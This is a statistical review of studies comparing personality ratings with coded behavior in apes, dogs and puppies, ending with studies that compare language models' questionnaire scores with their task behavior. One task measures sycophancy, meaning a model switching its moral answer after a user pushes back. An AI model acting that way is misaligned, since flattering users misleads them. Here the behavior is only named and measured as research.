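The trainer and the coders watched the same videos, so an unusual day could affect both sets of scores and raise their agreement, as it could with the keeper who rated her ferrets after watching the observation hour. Suppose that half of the variation in how warmly collies greet the experimenter comes from lasting differences between dogs, 30 percent from the day of filming and 20 percent from scoring error. If a coder and a trainer watch the same video and their errors are independent, their scores correlate .80, because both reflect the lasting differences and the effects of the day. If the trainer watches a video made on another day, the scores share only the lasting differences and correlate .50.

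If an owner knew each dog's lasting friendliness to strangers exactly, the owner's ratings would correlate .71 with the codes (the square root of .50), because the codes also contain the effects of the day and scoring error. A trainer who has seen the dog once, on a screen, would agree with the codes better than this owner. A higher correlation with the codes is therefore weak evidence that the trainer judged the dogs' characters more accurately.

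Because the trainer and the coders used the same recording, they also scored the same events. In one part of the test, the owner shows the dog how to lift the lid off a bin with sausage inside, then lets it try. Coders recorded how soon the dog succeeded. The trainer rated the dog's "problem solving ability" on the same attempt, and whether it asked for help. Both ratings went into Placid disposition, where poor problem solving raises the score. This probably accounts for much of the −.59 correlation between Placid disposition and coded Problem orientation. The owner questionnaire had no items on this task.

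Turcsán and colleagues give similar reasons for the difference between the trainer and the owners. They point out that their instruments covered only some of the same content, and that a dog may behave differently in a test than at home. They also argue, as Murray and Diaz did about chimpanzees, that ratings cover more than behavioral codes do, which would explain why even the trainer's correlations were mostly moderate.

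The effects of the day and the method are hard to separate in this study. The researchers compared both sets of ratings with the codes but not with each other, so it is unclear whether the trainer and the owners agreed. The owners were also in the room for most of the test and took part in it, so they could have adjusted their answers to what they saw. The low correlations between their ratings and the codes suggest that they mostly based their answers on the dogs' behavior at home.

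The researchers also retested 37 of the dogs after an average of 3.8 years, in another room and with another experimenter. The published coefficients for the five coded components range from .48 to .75, but these are for the average of the two tests. In the same analysis, agreement between one test and the other ranges from .32 for Novelty seeking to .60 for Activity-independence. Some of the disagreement must come from the dogs growing older. Still, an owner's questionnaire could hardly be expected to agree with a component much better than the component agrees with itself, which for Novelty seeking is only .32 after nearly four years.

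Ratings were as stable over time as codes in *Personality Consistency in Dogs* (Fratkin, Sinn and colleagues, 2013), which combined 31 studies that had assessed the same dogs at least twice. The average correlation between the first and second assessments was .42, both in studies that used codes each time and in studies that used ratings each time. Because these figures compare each method only with itself, they do not measure how well ratings agree with codes. Fratkin and colleagues had expected ratings to be more consistent, since raters can average over more behavior. They suggest that this advantage did not appear because few of the raters knew the dogs well. Only 24 percent of the rating studies used people with long-term knowledge of the dog, such as owners.

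### Two-month-old puppies

*Does Subjective Rating Reflect Behavioural Coding?* (Barnard, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues, 2016) covered 154 puppies of 21 breeds, with no more than two from any litter, rated by people who did not know them well. The researchers visited each breeder and set up a pen five meters square, containing objects such as a plastic dog, a mirror, a street cone, a squeaky toy and a doll the size of a small child. Each puppy spent five minutes in the pen. The breeder sat in the middle and did not interact with the puppy, while a researcher sat on the ground in one corner and petted it briefly if it came to her.

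Two observers coded the videos by timing 11 kinds of behavior that could not overlap. Another researcher, who did not know the coding scheme, watched the same videos and rated every puppy on adjectives from a questionnaire for adult dogs. The codes and the ratings each formed a few groups, and the researchers compared the two sets of groups. They also tested 18 puppies again two months later. For each coded behavior, the table shows the rated trait closest in meaning and the correlations over time for the adjectives that define that trait most directly.

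| Coded behavior | Closest rated trait | Code with rating, same video | Code, two months apart | Rating, two months apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exuberant attitude: running, bounding up to things | Extraversion | .57 | .69 | .80 |
| Cautious attitude: watching from afar, hesitant approach | Neuroticism | .42 | .50 | .67 |
| Social interaction: greeting, jumping up, sitting on laps | Amicability | .45 | −.23 | .24 |
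| Playful interaction | Persistence | .45 | .42 | .33 |
| Behavior unrelated to the objects or people | Reservedness | .61 | −.20 | .56 |

Barnard and colleagues call this a good correspondence between the two methods, and the values in the third column are higher than most of those for the Border Collies. For friendliness, though, the agreement may mostly reflect how the puppies behaved in one test rather than a lasting trait. The coders and the rater broadly agreed about which puppies were friendly in the first test, but neither the codes nor the ratings were consistent between the first and second tests. Barnard and colleagues suggest that sociability may be especially sensitive during development, or that 18 puppies were too few. Both explanations are possible, and in a group of that size a correlation must exceed about .47 to be significant.

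The two methods also used some of the same words. The codes included "exuberant approach" and "cautious approach", and the adjectives included "exuberant" and "cautious". The coding scheme defined its terms by posture, speed and tail position. For example, an exuberant puppy held its tail higher than its back and wagged it fast. But deciding whether an approach was cautious, or merely calm and direct, is a judgment close to the rater's. The two coders agreed less about cautious approaches (.58) than about any other behavior.

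The ratings did not separate the traits well. Extraversion correlated .74 with Amicability, and coded exuberance was significantly related to all five rated traits. Amicability was slightly more strongly related to exuberance (.49) than to social interaction (.45). The rater may have formed a general impression of how lively each puppy was and let it influence the other ratings. Alternatively, friendly puppies may actually be more exuberant, and the exuberance code did include approaches to people.

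Pooling 21 breeds could have created correlations that do not hold within any one breed. Raters can also see a dog's breed on the video and may expect certain behavior from that breed.

### Owners' judgments against strangers' judgments

Gosling, Kwan and John (2003), in *A Dog's Got Personality*, asked owners to rate their dogs on a questionnaire adapted from one for people, and compared the answers with the judgments of strangers who had watched the dogs. The questionnaire covered Energy, Affection, Emotional Reactivity and Intelligence, which correspond to four of the five traits in the most widely used model of human personality. The researchers concluded that people can judge dogs about as accurately as they judge other people.

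This study compared owners' ratings with other people's ratings, not with counted behavior, so some of the agreement could come from ideas about dogs that owners and strangers share. Turcsán and colleagues observe that ratings from video usually correlate more strongly with owner questionnaires than with codes from video. They also name this study as one whose two instruments were designed to match, which raises the correlation further. Even so, the correlations were modest. Barnard and colleagues put them at between .2 and .4 for similar traits in this study and two later ones.

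Mirkó, Dóka and Miklósi (2013), in *Association between subjective rating and behaviour coding and the role of experience*, repeated the comparison with owners and strangers who filled in the same questionnaire. They recorded 33 beagles in a series of short tests. Then 99 strangers each watched one dog's video, alone and only once, and rated the dog. A third of the strangers were dog trainers, a third owned dogs and a third had never owned one, so each beagle had one rating from its owner and one from each group of strangers. Using only beagles kept breed stereotypes from increasing agreement between raters.

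The owners' ratings of sociability toward strangers, activity and aggressiveness correlated with those of all three groups who rated the dogs from video, including people who had never kept a dog. On trainability, the three groups agreed with each other but not with the owners. Sharing a recording would produce this pattern, because each group saw the same dog obey or ignore its owner on one day, while the owner knew how many weeks it had taken to learn to sit. The owners may also have rated their dogs too favorably. The groups' agreement does not show whether they did, because none of the groups had seen anything but the video.

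### Owner questionnaires against coded tests

Mirkó and colleagues also compared owners' answers with behavior codes, using 100 dogs of 27 breeds and some mongrels. Owners filled in the questionnaire before the test, so the dogs' behavior in the test could not influence their answers. The researchers decided in advance which item should match which behavior.

| Owner's item | Behavior in the test | Correlation |
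|---|---|---|
| "Likes fetching balls" | Playing with a ball | .47 |
| "Likes fetching balls" | Playing with a tug toy | .25 |
| "Initiative" | Time taken to approach the experimenter | −.25 |
| "Initiative" | Time spent playing with the experimenter | .24 |
| "Shows a tendency to bark" | Growling, biting or attacking when the experimenter takes a bone away | .25 |
| "Shows a tendency to bark" | Time needed to take a DNA sample from the dog's mouth | .30 |
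| "Not afraid of noises" | Reaction to an umbrella opening suddenly | None found |
| "Not lazy", "overactive" | Activity when left to move freely | None found |
| Four items on trainability | Solving a problem, playing with the owner, letting the owner lay it on its side, watching a swinging sausage | None found |

Owner ratings matched test behavior best for ball play, where the owner threw the ball, as many owners do with their dogs every week. The matches were weakest where the researchers had to assume that a word and a test referred to the same thing. An owner who says that a dog is not afraid of noises may be thinking of fireworks, whereas the umbrella in the test is mainly something the dog sees. Similarly, a dog rated as trainable because it learns quickly from its owner at home may have little reason to work out how to get at a piece of meat in a park.

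The two studies agree that owners' ratings of how active a dog is correspond poorly to how much it moves in a test. The match was better in a study of German Shepherds by Eniko Kubinyi and others, cited by Barnard and colleagues, in which owners' ratings of activity and impulsiveness correlated .53 with activity in the tests. That study combined four test situations and asked about a narrow trait closer in content to the behavior measured, and both may have raised the correlation. The correlation for inattentiveness was only .25.

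The largest comparison of this kind comes from Sweden. Svartberg (2021), in *The hierarchical structure of dog personality in a new behavioural assessment*, analyzed results from 12,117 dogs of 267 breeds on a standard test that breeders and owners use. The test takes about 45 minutes, and a trained rater gives each dog up to 241 scores. The scores fall between codes and ratings, because the rater chooses a step on a scale but a written description of behavior defines each step.

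Svartberg compared the resulting components with raters' general impressions during the test and with a web questionnaire in which owners described the dog's everyday behavior. Agreement with the impressions was generally high. Agreement with the owners' reports was moderate to high for Sociability, Playfulness and Non-social fearfulness. The higher agreement with the impressions is expected, since the impressions and the scores came from the same 45 minutes. The owners' reports are stronger evidence that behavior in the test carries over to everyday life. However, each test includes a spoken summary of how the dog did, and owners who answered the questionnaire afterwards could have repeated some of it.

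Svartberg also examined how broad a component should be to predict what owners reported. He divided the scores first into one component, then into two, and so on up to 28. The broad components predicted a wide range of everyday behavior. Sociability, for example, was the best predictor of how a dog treated unfamiliar people and dogs. But no component predicted fear of noises until he had divided the scores into twelve. The Swedish test includes a rattling metal barrel and gunshots, so it exposed the dogs to the kind of thing their owners had in mind, as the umbrella in the Hungarian study did not.

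## How large the link is and what limits it

Published correlations between trait ratings and recorded behavior range from about zero to .76 in apes, and almost as widely in macaques, baboons and dogs. An average is hard to calculate because researchers have differed in how they chose behaviors, how long they watched, and which results they published.

### Published averages

No review appears to give an average correlation between ratings and behavior across animal species. Gosling's *From mice to men* (2001) reviewed research on many species and concluded that ratings were generally reliable and showed "some validity". *Potential applications of personality assessments to the management of non-human primates* (Norman, Rowden and Cowlishaw, 2021) collected 69 primate studies published since 2010. Two thirds of them used trait ratings, but only 16 percent combined ratings with coded everyday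 behavior, and another 9 percent combined ratings with tests. In 2025 Murray and Diaz still described a lack of research on whether ratings and coded behavior give similar measures.

Norman and colleagues counted significant results instead of averaging effect sizes. In studies of animal management, 80 percent of 25 outcomes, such as whether a chimpanzee took part in training, were significantly related to personality. This count is generous because an outcome had to be related to only one of the traits in the study. Only about 30 percent of the roughly 120 trait-outcome pairs in the review were significant. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent, so personality does seem to be related to these outcomes, but the count doesn't show how strongly. Not all the studies measured personality with ratings.

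Jones and Gosling (2005) combined 11 studies that had compared assessments of dogs' temperament with the dogs' behavior or with other assessments. Where a study had made no prediction, two experts who did not know its results decided which measures should be related. The average correlation across seven traits was .41. Giving more weight to studies with more dogs lowered it to .18 according to the paper's table, or .23 according to its text.

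Most of this drop comes from one study of 630 dogs, by Erik Wilsson and Per-Erik Sundgren, which compared tests of puppies with trainers' ratings of the same dogs as adults. The correlations were tiny. For example, the speed at which a puppy picked up a ball correlated .01 with its rated "prey drive" months or years later. Without this study, the weighted average is .42. Jones and Gosling think the correlations were low because puppies are harder to assess than adult dogs. Another study in their review, which gave puppies and older dogs the same tests, supports this explanation (.25 for puppies and .41 for older dogs).

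Jones and Gosling also report that Wilsson and Sundgren gave sizes only for significant correlations. With 630 dogs, a correlation must exceed about .08 to be significant, so .01 cannot be an ordinary significant correlation. It may be some other statistic, such as a regression coefficient. In that case it should not be in the average, and about .40 is the better figure for dogs.

Even this figure partly reflects agreement between ratings, because some of the 11 studies compared ratings with other ratings instead of behavior codes. In a study by van der Borg and colleagues of 81 shelter dogs, adopters reported on six problems, such as pulling on the leash. Their reports correlated .46 on average with a questionnaire that the dogs' caretakers had filled in, but only .23 with the evaluations of people who had tested the dogs. An average that mixes the two comparisons will be higher than one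 based on tests alone.

Netto and Planta came closer to comparing ratings with counted bites. They put 112 dogs through 43 short tests designed to provoke aggression and recorded attempts to bite. Owners' reports of whether their dogs had a history of biting correlated .31 with these attempts, and .25 when the researchers also counted snapping.

### Sizes in the main studies

The table lists the studies that allow the most direct comparison of ratings with behavior. It omits minus signs where researchers expected a negative correlation. It also omits Gosling's hyena study because that study had no behavior codes.

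| Study | Animals | Were raters and coders blind? | Number of correlations | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlstead and colleagues | 53 black rhinoceroses | Not stated | 48 | 12 significant, from .26 to .39 |
| Uher and Asendorpf, behavior descriptions | 20 great apes | Yes, with exceptions in two tests | 17 | .56 on average |
| Uher and Asendorpf, adjectives | The same 20 apes | Yes, with exceptions in two tests | 17 | .35 on average |
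| Carter and colleagues | 58 baboons | Raters saw no experiments | 2 | .56, and one not significant |
| Staes and colleagues | 44 bonobos | Mostly different people; blinding not stated | 24 | Largely unrelated, with a few clear links |
| Katayama and colleagues | 32 Japanese macaques | Raters had not collected the codes | 6 (regression figures) | −.02 to .26, none significant |
| Turcsán and colleagues, trainer | 101 Border Collies | Trainer blind, but used the same videos | 12 predicted | .42 on average |
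| Turcsán and colleagues, owners | 207 Border Collies | Owners were present at the test | 6 predicted | .18 to .23, with one reversed |
| Barnard and colleagues | 154 puppies | Rater blind, but used the same videos | 5 closest pairs | .50 on average |
| Mirkó and colleagues | 100 dogs | Owners answered before the test | 6 found, others absent | .24 to .47 where found |

Most correlations lie between about .20 and .55 when researchers matched ratings with particular behaviors, and close to zero when they compared broad, unmatched components. These ranges come from reading the studies above, not from a statistical average. Two of the higher correlations come from raters and coders who used the same videos, and the highest average comes from keepers who judged descriptions of acts that closely resembled the tests.

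### How unreliable measures shrink a correlation

Unreliable measurement makes correlations smaller, an effect known as attenuation. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated to each other, its size follows from a formula:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the behavior record)

The true *r* is the correlation researchers would find if neither measure contained chance error. Suppose it is .80, the ratings have a reliability of .60 (the average agreement between observers in the dog studies that Jones and Gosling reviewed), and the behavior has a repeatability of .29 from one observation period to the next. Two of the grooming codes for the Kyoto macaques had similar repeatabilities, .23 and .32. With a single observation period, the expected correlation is .80 × √(.60 × .29), or .33, so even a very strong link would produce a correlation similar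 to Mischel's personality coefficient.

A second period of observation helps. The Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of an average of *k* measurements that each have reliability *R*:

reliability of the average = *kR* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

For two periods this is 2 × .29 ÷ 1.29, or about .45, which raises the expected correlation to .80 × √(.60 × .45), or .42. The table gives the results for longer observation.

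| Periods of observation | Reliability of the behavior record | Expected correlation when the true one is .80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .29 | .33 |
| 2 | .45 | .42 |
| 4 | .62 | .49 |
| 10 | .80 | .56 |
| No limit | 1.00 | .62 |

Observing for longer raises the correlation by less and less, and never above .62, because the ratings are unreliable. Adding raters is the only way past that limit. If four keepers each have a reliability of .60, the Spearman-Brown formula gives their average rating a reliability of .86, and with ten periods of observation the expected correlation is .66.

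Few studies have many raters. Pritchard (2026), in *The state and expectations of interrater reliability in nonhuman personality research*, gathered published figures on how well raters of primates agree. In half of its 46 samples, the average number of raters per animal was three or fewer. Researchers usually publish two figures for agreement, one for a single typical rater and one for the average of all the raters. If they averaged the ratings before correlating them with behavior, the second figure belongs in the attenuation formula. Using the first would understate the ratings' reliability and overstate the true correlation.

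Reliability also varies between traits. Gosling and Vazire cite a study of chimpanzees in which agreement between observers was .61 for "dominant" and .10 for "erratic". One observer's ratings of "dominant" could be expected to correlate at most .78 (the square root of .61) with even a perfect record of behavior. For "erratic" the limit would be .32, so a weak correlation would be little evidence about whether chimpanzees differ in how erratic they are.

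### Choosing the right reliability

Two observers who code the same video may agree almost perfectly about what an animal did that day, but only repeated observation on different occasions can show how typical the behavior was. In a study of common marmosets, *Age, but not hand preference, is related to personality traits*, agreement between observers was .93 or higher. The behaviors that the researchers kept had an average repeatability of .68 between two five-hour blocks of observation, and the three that they dropped had values between .19 and .34. Putting .93 into the attenuation formula would imply that the behavior records contained almost no error.

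Many behaviors are less repeatable than those of the marmosets. In 2009, Alison Bell and colleagues combined 114 studies of many species and found an average repeatability of .37. This average does not apply to every study, because repeatability depends on the time between observations and the length of each one.

Barnard and colleagues' results on puppy friendliness show how much depends on which measure of reliability is used. The two coders agreed fairly well on social interaction (.77), but the coded behavior correlated −.23 between two tests two months apart. Reliability between tests cannot be negative except by chance. With this negative value, the formula would require the square root of a negative number, so it cannot give a true correlation.

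Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities to estimate the true one. For the great apes in Leipzig, the ratings had reliabilities of .81 for descriptions and .83 for adjectives. Single behavior codes correlated .78 between two rounds of tests, which implies a reliability of about .88 for the average of both. The correction raises the description correlation only from .56 to about .66 and the adjective correlation from .35 to about .41. Measurement error therefore explains little of the gap between .35 and a perfect correlation. The rest probably arises because keepers understood an adjective to cover more behavior than the tests measured.

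For the Border Collies, owners' ratings of activity correlated .19 with coded activity. The coded measure had a test-retest reliability of .60 over nearly four years. If the owners' ratings were equally reliable, correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation to .32, which is still weak for two measures that are both called activity. Even .32 is probably too high for the time of the test, because the correction treats real changes in the dogs over those four years as measurement error.

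Correcting for unreliability can overstate the correlation. A low estimate of reliability can push the corrected value above 1, which is impossible. If raters and coders watched the same video, their errors are related, because an unusual day affects both. These shared errors raise the correlation, and the correction then enlarges it further.

### What a small sample can show

Chance also affects which animals are in a study. If researchers repeated the study with new animals, the correlation would differ each time, and it would vary most in small groups. Researchers describe this uncertainty with a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated by a method that would include the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. The table shows the interval for an observed correlation of .35 in groups of different sizes, using Ronald Fisher's standard approximation.

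| Number of animals | 95% interval around an observed .35 |
|---|---|
| 20 | −.11 to .69 |
| 50 | .08 to .57 |
| 100 | .16 to .51 |
| 200 | .22 to .47 |

With 20 animals, a correlation of .35 is compatible with no link and with a very strong one, so it does not prove either that ratings predict behavior or that they predict it only weakly. Animals in one zoo group also influence each other's behavior, so 20 animals may provide less information than the calculation assumes.

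An average of many correlations from one small group is still uncertain. Uher and Asendorpf's 17 correlations for adjectives came from the same apes and keepers, so one unusual gorilla or careless keeper would affect several of them at once. Their average is more trustworthy than any single correlation, but much less trustworthy than an average from 17 separate groups of apes.

Very small samples can also produce implausibly high figures. In one study that Jones and Gosling reviewed, observers' ratings of nine dogs correlated 1.00 with the dogs' fearful and submissive behavior and .13 with their dominant behavior. These were the only two results for the trait Jones and Gosling call Submissiveness, and they report an average of .88. A plain average would be .57, but the usual method of averaging gives extra weight to correlations near 1. Jones and Gosling do not rely on the .88, noting that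 its interval runs from 0 to 1.

Ignoring the sign of a correlation causes a subtler problem. Michael Hennessy and colleagues related shelter dogs' test behavior to problems that their new owners reported after adoption, with between 7 and 23 dogs in each comparison. Jones and Gosling identified six pairs of measures in this study that should have been unrelated. The correlations for those pairs averaged .37, ignoring minus signs, while the correlations that the experts did expect averaged .36.

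Chance can produce much of this pattern. The correlation between two unrelated measures is seldom exactly zero in a sample, and it counts as positive once its sign is dropped. The average size of such a chance correlation is about .17 with 23 dogs and .34 with seven. A correlation of .36 from a handful of dogs is therefore poor evidence of a link unless related measures are clearly more strongly correlated than unrelated ones.

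### Reporting only the significant results

Small samples become more misleading when researchers report only significant correlations. Suppose a rating and a behavior have a true correlation of .20, and 100 teams each test it with 30 animals. With that sample size, a correlation must exceed about .36 to be significant. About 18 teams would find a significant result, and their correlations would average about .45. Even if no team made a mistake, a reader who saw only those 18 results would think the link was more than twice as strong as it is.

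The same thing happens within a single study that tests many pairs, as Carlstead and colleagues did with their rhinoceroses. With 53 animals, a correlation must be about .27 or stronger to be significant, so the sample size set a minimum for their 12 significant correlations. The average of all 48 must be lower, perhaps much lower, since many pairs had no reason to be related.

*Personality, cognition and behavior in chimpanzees* has a table of behaviors that correlated with rated traits. For example, Extraversion correlated at about .70 with grooming and .61 with agonistic dominance (winning hostile encounters), though the researchers had not expected the link to dominance. They had predicted that ratings of Neuropsychoticism would be related to signs of anxiety, but found no such link. An average of only the table's values would include the unexpected correlation and leave out the failed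 prediction.

Jones and Gosling's average for responsiveness to training is .33, from eight correlations. In a ninth comparison, between owners' ratings of obedience and testers' observations, the researchers reported only that the two were "not correlated" and gave no figure. Counting it as zero would lower the average to about .30. The change is small because Jones and Gosling could see only one such gap. They could not adjust for failed comparisons that researchers had left out of their papers entirely.

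Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting every correlation, as Turcsán and colleagues did for the Border Collies, so that anyone calculating an average can include the weak and reversed ones.

Choosing the pairs in advance legitimately raises the typical correlation. A rating of friendliness should be related to grooming, but there is no reason to expect it to be related to finding hidden food, so an average over all possible pairs underestimates how well ratings work. Averaging a behavior over repeated tests also raises the correlation, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. The Leipzig study did both. Its correlation of .56 for descriptions is a reasonable guide to what a careful study can achieve when the keeper's question closely resembles the test, but it would be too optimistic as an estimate of how well the word "curious" predicts what an ape will do in a situation that nobody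 has mentioned to the keeper.

Unreliable measurement lowers published correlations, while selective reporting and shared recordings raise them. These effects vary in size from study to study, so they may not cancel out. The difference between the Leipzig average for adjectives and the Kyoto result, for example, could come from better tests, more agreement among keepers, differences between species, or chance.

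### How well people do

Jones and Gosling compared their dog results with studies of people, in which correlations between traits and behavior are typically between .20 and .30. In one study, by Delroy Paulhus and Nadine Bruce, people rated their own personalities and then joined a 20-minute discussion, after which observers rated them. The two sets of ratings correlated .24 on average across five traits. Jones and Gosling concluded that the dog figures were at least satisfactory.

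By that standard, most of the matched animal results are good. But the observers in Paulhus and Bruce's study rated people instead of counting their acts, and the other scores came from the people being rated. A closer parallel to the animal comparison is how well people know what they have just done.

Gosling, John and colleagues (1998), in *Do People Know How They Behave?*, asked people who had taken part in a group discussion how often they had performed particular acts in it. Observers counted the same acts on videotape. Agreement between the reports and the counts varied greatly from one act to another, even though people only had to describe one recent event, not judge their own character. Agreement depended partly on how easy the act was to observe. On average, people described themselves too favorably, and narcissistic people did so more than others.

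So a description and a behavior code can disagree even when both refer to the same acts on the same afternoon, not only when the description is of a lasting trait. Keepers who rate an ape have no reason to flatter themselves, though they may rate an ape they like too favorably. They also probably judge conspicuous behavior more accurately, as people did in the discussion.

Questionnaires also agree poorly with laboratory tasks meant to measure the same trait. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, give two main reasons. One is that many tasks measure differences between people unreliably. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink color of a word that spells another color, such as "red" printed in blue. Nearly everybody slows down, which makes the task useful for studying attention. But if everybody slows down by a similar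 amount, the task distinguishes poorly between people, and by the attenuation formula it cannot correlate strongly with anything.

The other reason is that the two methods measure different things. On a self-control questionnaire, people report how they usually behave in everyday life, where they can avoid temptations or give in to them. In a laboratory task, they usually follow instructions and perform as well as they can for a few minutes. More trials would make the task more reliable, but it still would not measure everyday habits. Similarly, a dog that is lively at home may sit still in a strange room, so its owner and a tester may be describing different behavior.

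The first of these reasons may affect animal tests less. Before calculating any correlations, the researchers in Vienna dropped measures on which the dogs hardly differed, and the apes in Leipzig differed greatly in how long they spent with a new object. A test chosen because individuals react to it differently is more likely to agree with ratings than one chosen because nearly everybody reacts the same way.

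## Language models' questionnaire scores and their behavior in tasks

A language model's questionnaire scores come from the model itself, not from a keeper or an owner, and early studies of models' personalities mostly did not check these scores against behavior. In 2023 Tom Sühr and colleagues questioned the scores because models' answers did not form the same components as people's answers to the same items. In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models' answers to survey questions often differ from their free-form answers. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with behavior in tasks taken from psychology and concluded that the scores do not correspond to the behavior, which they call a dissociation.

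### From prompt to score

A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Its developers first train it on a huge collection of text, then usually train it further to follow instructions. A model with this further training is called instruction-tuned. The text a researcher gives the model is called the prompt. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of words is, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A new conversation normally contains no record of earlier ones.

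Han and colleagues used the Big Five Inventory, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to be anxious and easily upset). They also used a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control one's behavior in pursuit of a goal. Each prompt gave the model one statement to rate with a single number from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The model's self-report score for a trait combines its answers to all the statements about that trait.

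Four tasks provided five measures of behavior.

| Measure | What the model had to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Choose how many of 32 cards to turn over; good cards add points, and a bad card costs points and ends the game | Number of cards |
| Implicit bias | Assign words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two groups, such as Black and White | How one-sidedly it assigned them |
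| Honesty about knowledge | Answer a factual question in one word and state its confidence from 0 to 10 | Confidence compared with accuracy |
| Consistency of confidence | State its confidence in the same answer again | Difference between the two statements |
| Sycophancy | Answer yes or no to a moral dilemma, then answer again after a user argues for the opposite | Share of answers that changed |

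A program can score all of the models' behavior in these tasks by counting, so a coder's opinion of the model cannot affect the record. But the behavior is always text, usually just a number or a yes-or-no answer.

### Han and colleagues' results

The researchers tested 12 instruction-tuned models. The smallest was a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), and the largest included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They ran each model on each questionnaire and task 27 times, three times for each combination of three short general prompts (one of them empty) and three temperatures.

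Han and colleagues used research on people to predict the direction of most associations between traits and behavior. For example, conscientious people tend to take fewer risks, so a higher conscientiousness score should go with fewer cards. They then estimated each association with regression and counted how many were significant and how many of those were in the predicted direction.

| Trait | Associations that were significant | Significant associations in the direction found in people |
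|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31.7% | 42.1% |
| Conscientiousness | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| Extraversion | 20.0% | 54.6% |
| Agreeableness | 26.7% | 75.0% |
| Neuroticism | 18.2% | 30.0% |
| Self-regulation | 20.0% | 58.0% |
| Average | 24% | 52% |

Guessing the directions would get about 50 percent right. The researchers also calculated, for each model, the share of all associations that ran in the predicted direction, whether significant or not. It was 43 to 50 percent for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for the largest Qwen model, the only one clearly above chance. (These figures are from the September 2025 version. ICML, a machine learning conference, has since listed *The Personality Illusion* among its posters for 2026.)

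Of the associations, 24 percent were significant, compared with the roughly 5 percent expected if questionnaire scores and behavior were unrelated. Chance alone therefore doesn't explain the results, but it is unclear why the directions of the associations look random.

### Twenty-seven runs of one model

The animal studies compare different individuals, but Han and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each model and each task, so their main results compare runs of the same model. The published percentages fit this description, since 12 models with five measures each give 60 associations, and the 31.7 percent reported for openness is 19 out of 60.

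The equivalent for ferrets would be to take one ferret, have its keeper rate its aggression on 27 Mondays, count its bites on 27 Thursdays, and check whether it bit more often in weeks with higher ratings. A keeper who can tell an aggressive ferret from a gentle one might still fail this test, because it involves only one ferret.

The test is even harder for a language model. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up by the same group, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) explain that the earlier study ran questionnaires and tasks in separate conversations and linked them only by matching the settings. A questionnaire run and the card game paired with it share a prompt and a temperature, but neither conversation can affect the other. The regression also adjusts for prompt and temperature, which removes much of what the paired runs have in common. The remaining differences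 between runs are probably mostly chance, and chance in one conversation does not predict chance in another. The regression would therefore probably show little or no association even if the questionnaire distinguished perfectly between agreeable and disagreeable models.

This doesn't explain why 24 percent of the associations were significant. One possible reason is that a model at low temperature gives nearly the same answers each time, so 27 runs contain much less information than 27 independent observations. A regression that treats the runs as independent will produce too many significant associations, in random directions. Prompt and temperature may also have combined effects that the adjustment misses. Both explanations are guesses, but they fit the pattern of many significant associations with no consistent direction.

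The paper's appendix also gives results for groups of models. The researchers mention adjusting these for prompt and temperature but not for the model, so the results probably mix differences between models with differences between runs. Higher agreeableness scores went with less sycophancy in the six small models (a regression coefficient of −10.46) and more in the six large models (6.61). Both results were statistically significant, but the coefficient for all 12 models together (0.91) was not. Each group contains only six models, however many times each one ran.

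The closest parallel to the animal studies would be to average each model's 27 runs and correlate the averages across the 12 models. Han and colleagues plot these averages but base their conclusions on the separate regressions. With only 12 models, a correlation would have to exceed about .58 to be statistically significant, so this comparison could have detected only a very strong link.

### Restricted range

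A correlation also shrinks when the individuals, or the runs, hardly differ on one of the measures. Statisticians call this restricted range. If the scatter around the trend stays the same, the shrinkage follows a formula:

*r* in the narrow group = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Here *r* is the correlation in the full group, and *u* is the spread of scores in the narrow group divided by the spread in the full group. The table shows what happens to a correlation of .60.

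| Spread compared with the full group | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same | .60 |
| Half | .35 |
| A quarter | .18 |
| A tenth | .07 |

The scores of one instruction-tuned model probably span a small part of the range found across all models. Han and colleagues' results suggest this. They compared six models before and after instruction tuning and report that the tuned versions' scores varied 40 percent less between runs on the Big Five and 45 percent less on self-regulation, though a figure in the same paper puts the reduction at 60 to 66 percent. They see this as a sign that training consolidates a model's personality. It also leaves less variation in scores that could be related to behavior, and they note in the appendix that in some cases a model's score on a trait varied too little to analyze.

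Scores may also vary little between models. Instruction tuning raised openness and agreeableness and lowered neuroticism, so developers who train their models in similar ways will tend to produce similar scores. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) suggests that models also behave similarly. It had 20 leading models from ten providers choose tasks and then do them, and all 20 had similar preferences. Like the similarly bred Border Collies in Vienna, similarly trained models may differ too little for a questionnaire to tell them apart.

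### Counting correct signs

The 52 percent is the share of associations that were in the predicted direction, and it does not measure how strong they were. Ten correlations of .02 in the predicted direction would score 100 percent. Five correlations of .70 and five of −.70 would score 50 percent, although all ten would be strong. In the Border Collie study, the trainer's and the owners' ratings likewise had equal success rates, although the trainer's correlations were much stronger.

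Suppose every model had a true correlation of .20 across its runs, in the direction found in people. With 27 independent runs per model, about 84 percent of the observed correlations would be in that direction, as would nearly all the significant ones. Han and colleagues found about half in that direction. This is good evidence against a modest link that holds across runs of every model, but we can learn little from it about links between models.

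The signs are also not independent of each other. Based on research on people, all five desirable traits should go with more consistency of confidence, and neuroticism with less. Instruction-tuned models that scored high on one desirable trait tended to score high on the others, so if the runs with the most favorable questionnaire answers were also the most consistent, all six signs could be correct together. The 82 percent for the largest Qwen model is about 23 correct signs out of 28. That result would be very unlikely by chance if the signs were 28 independent coin tosses, but much less unlikely if they amounted to only a handful.

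### Traits and tasks that are only loosely related

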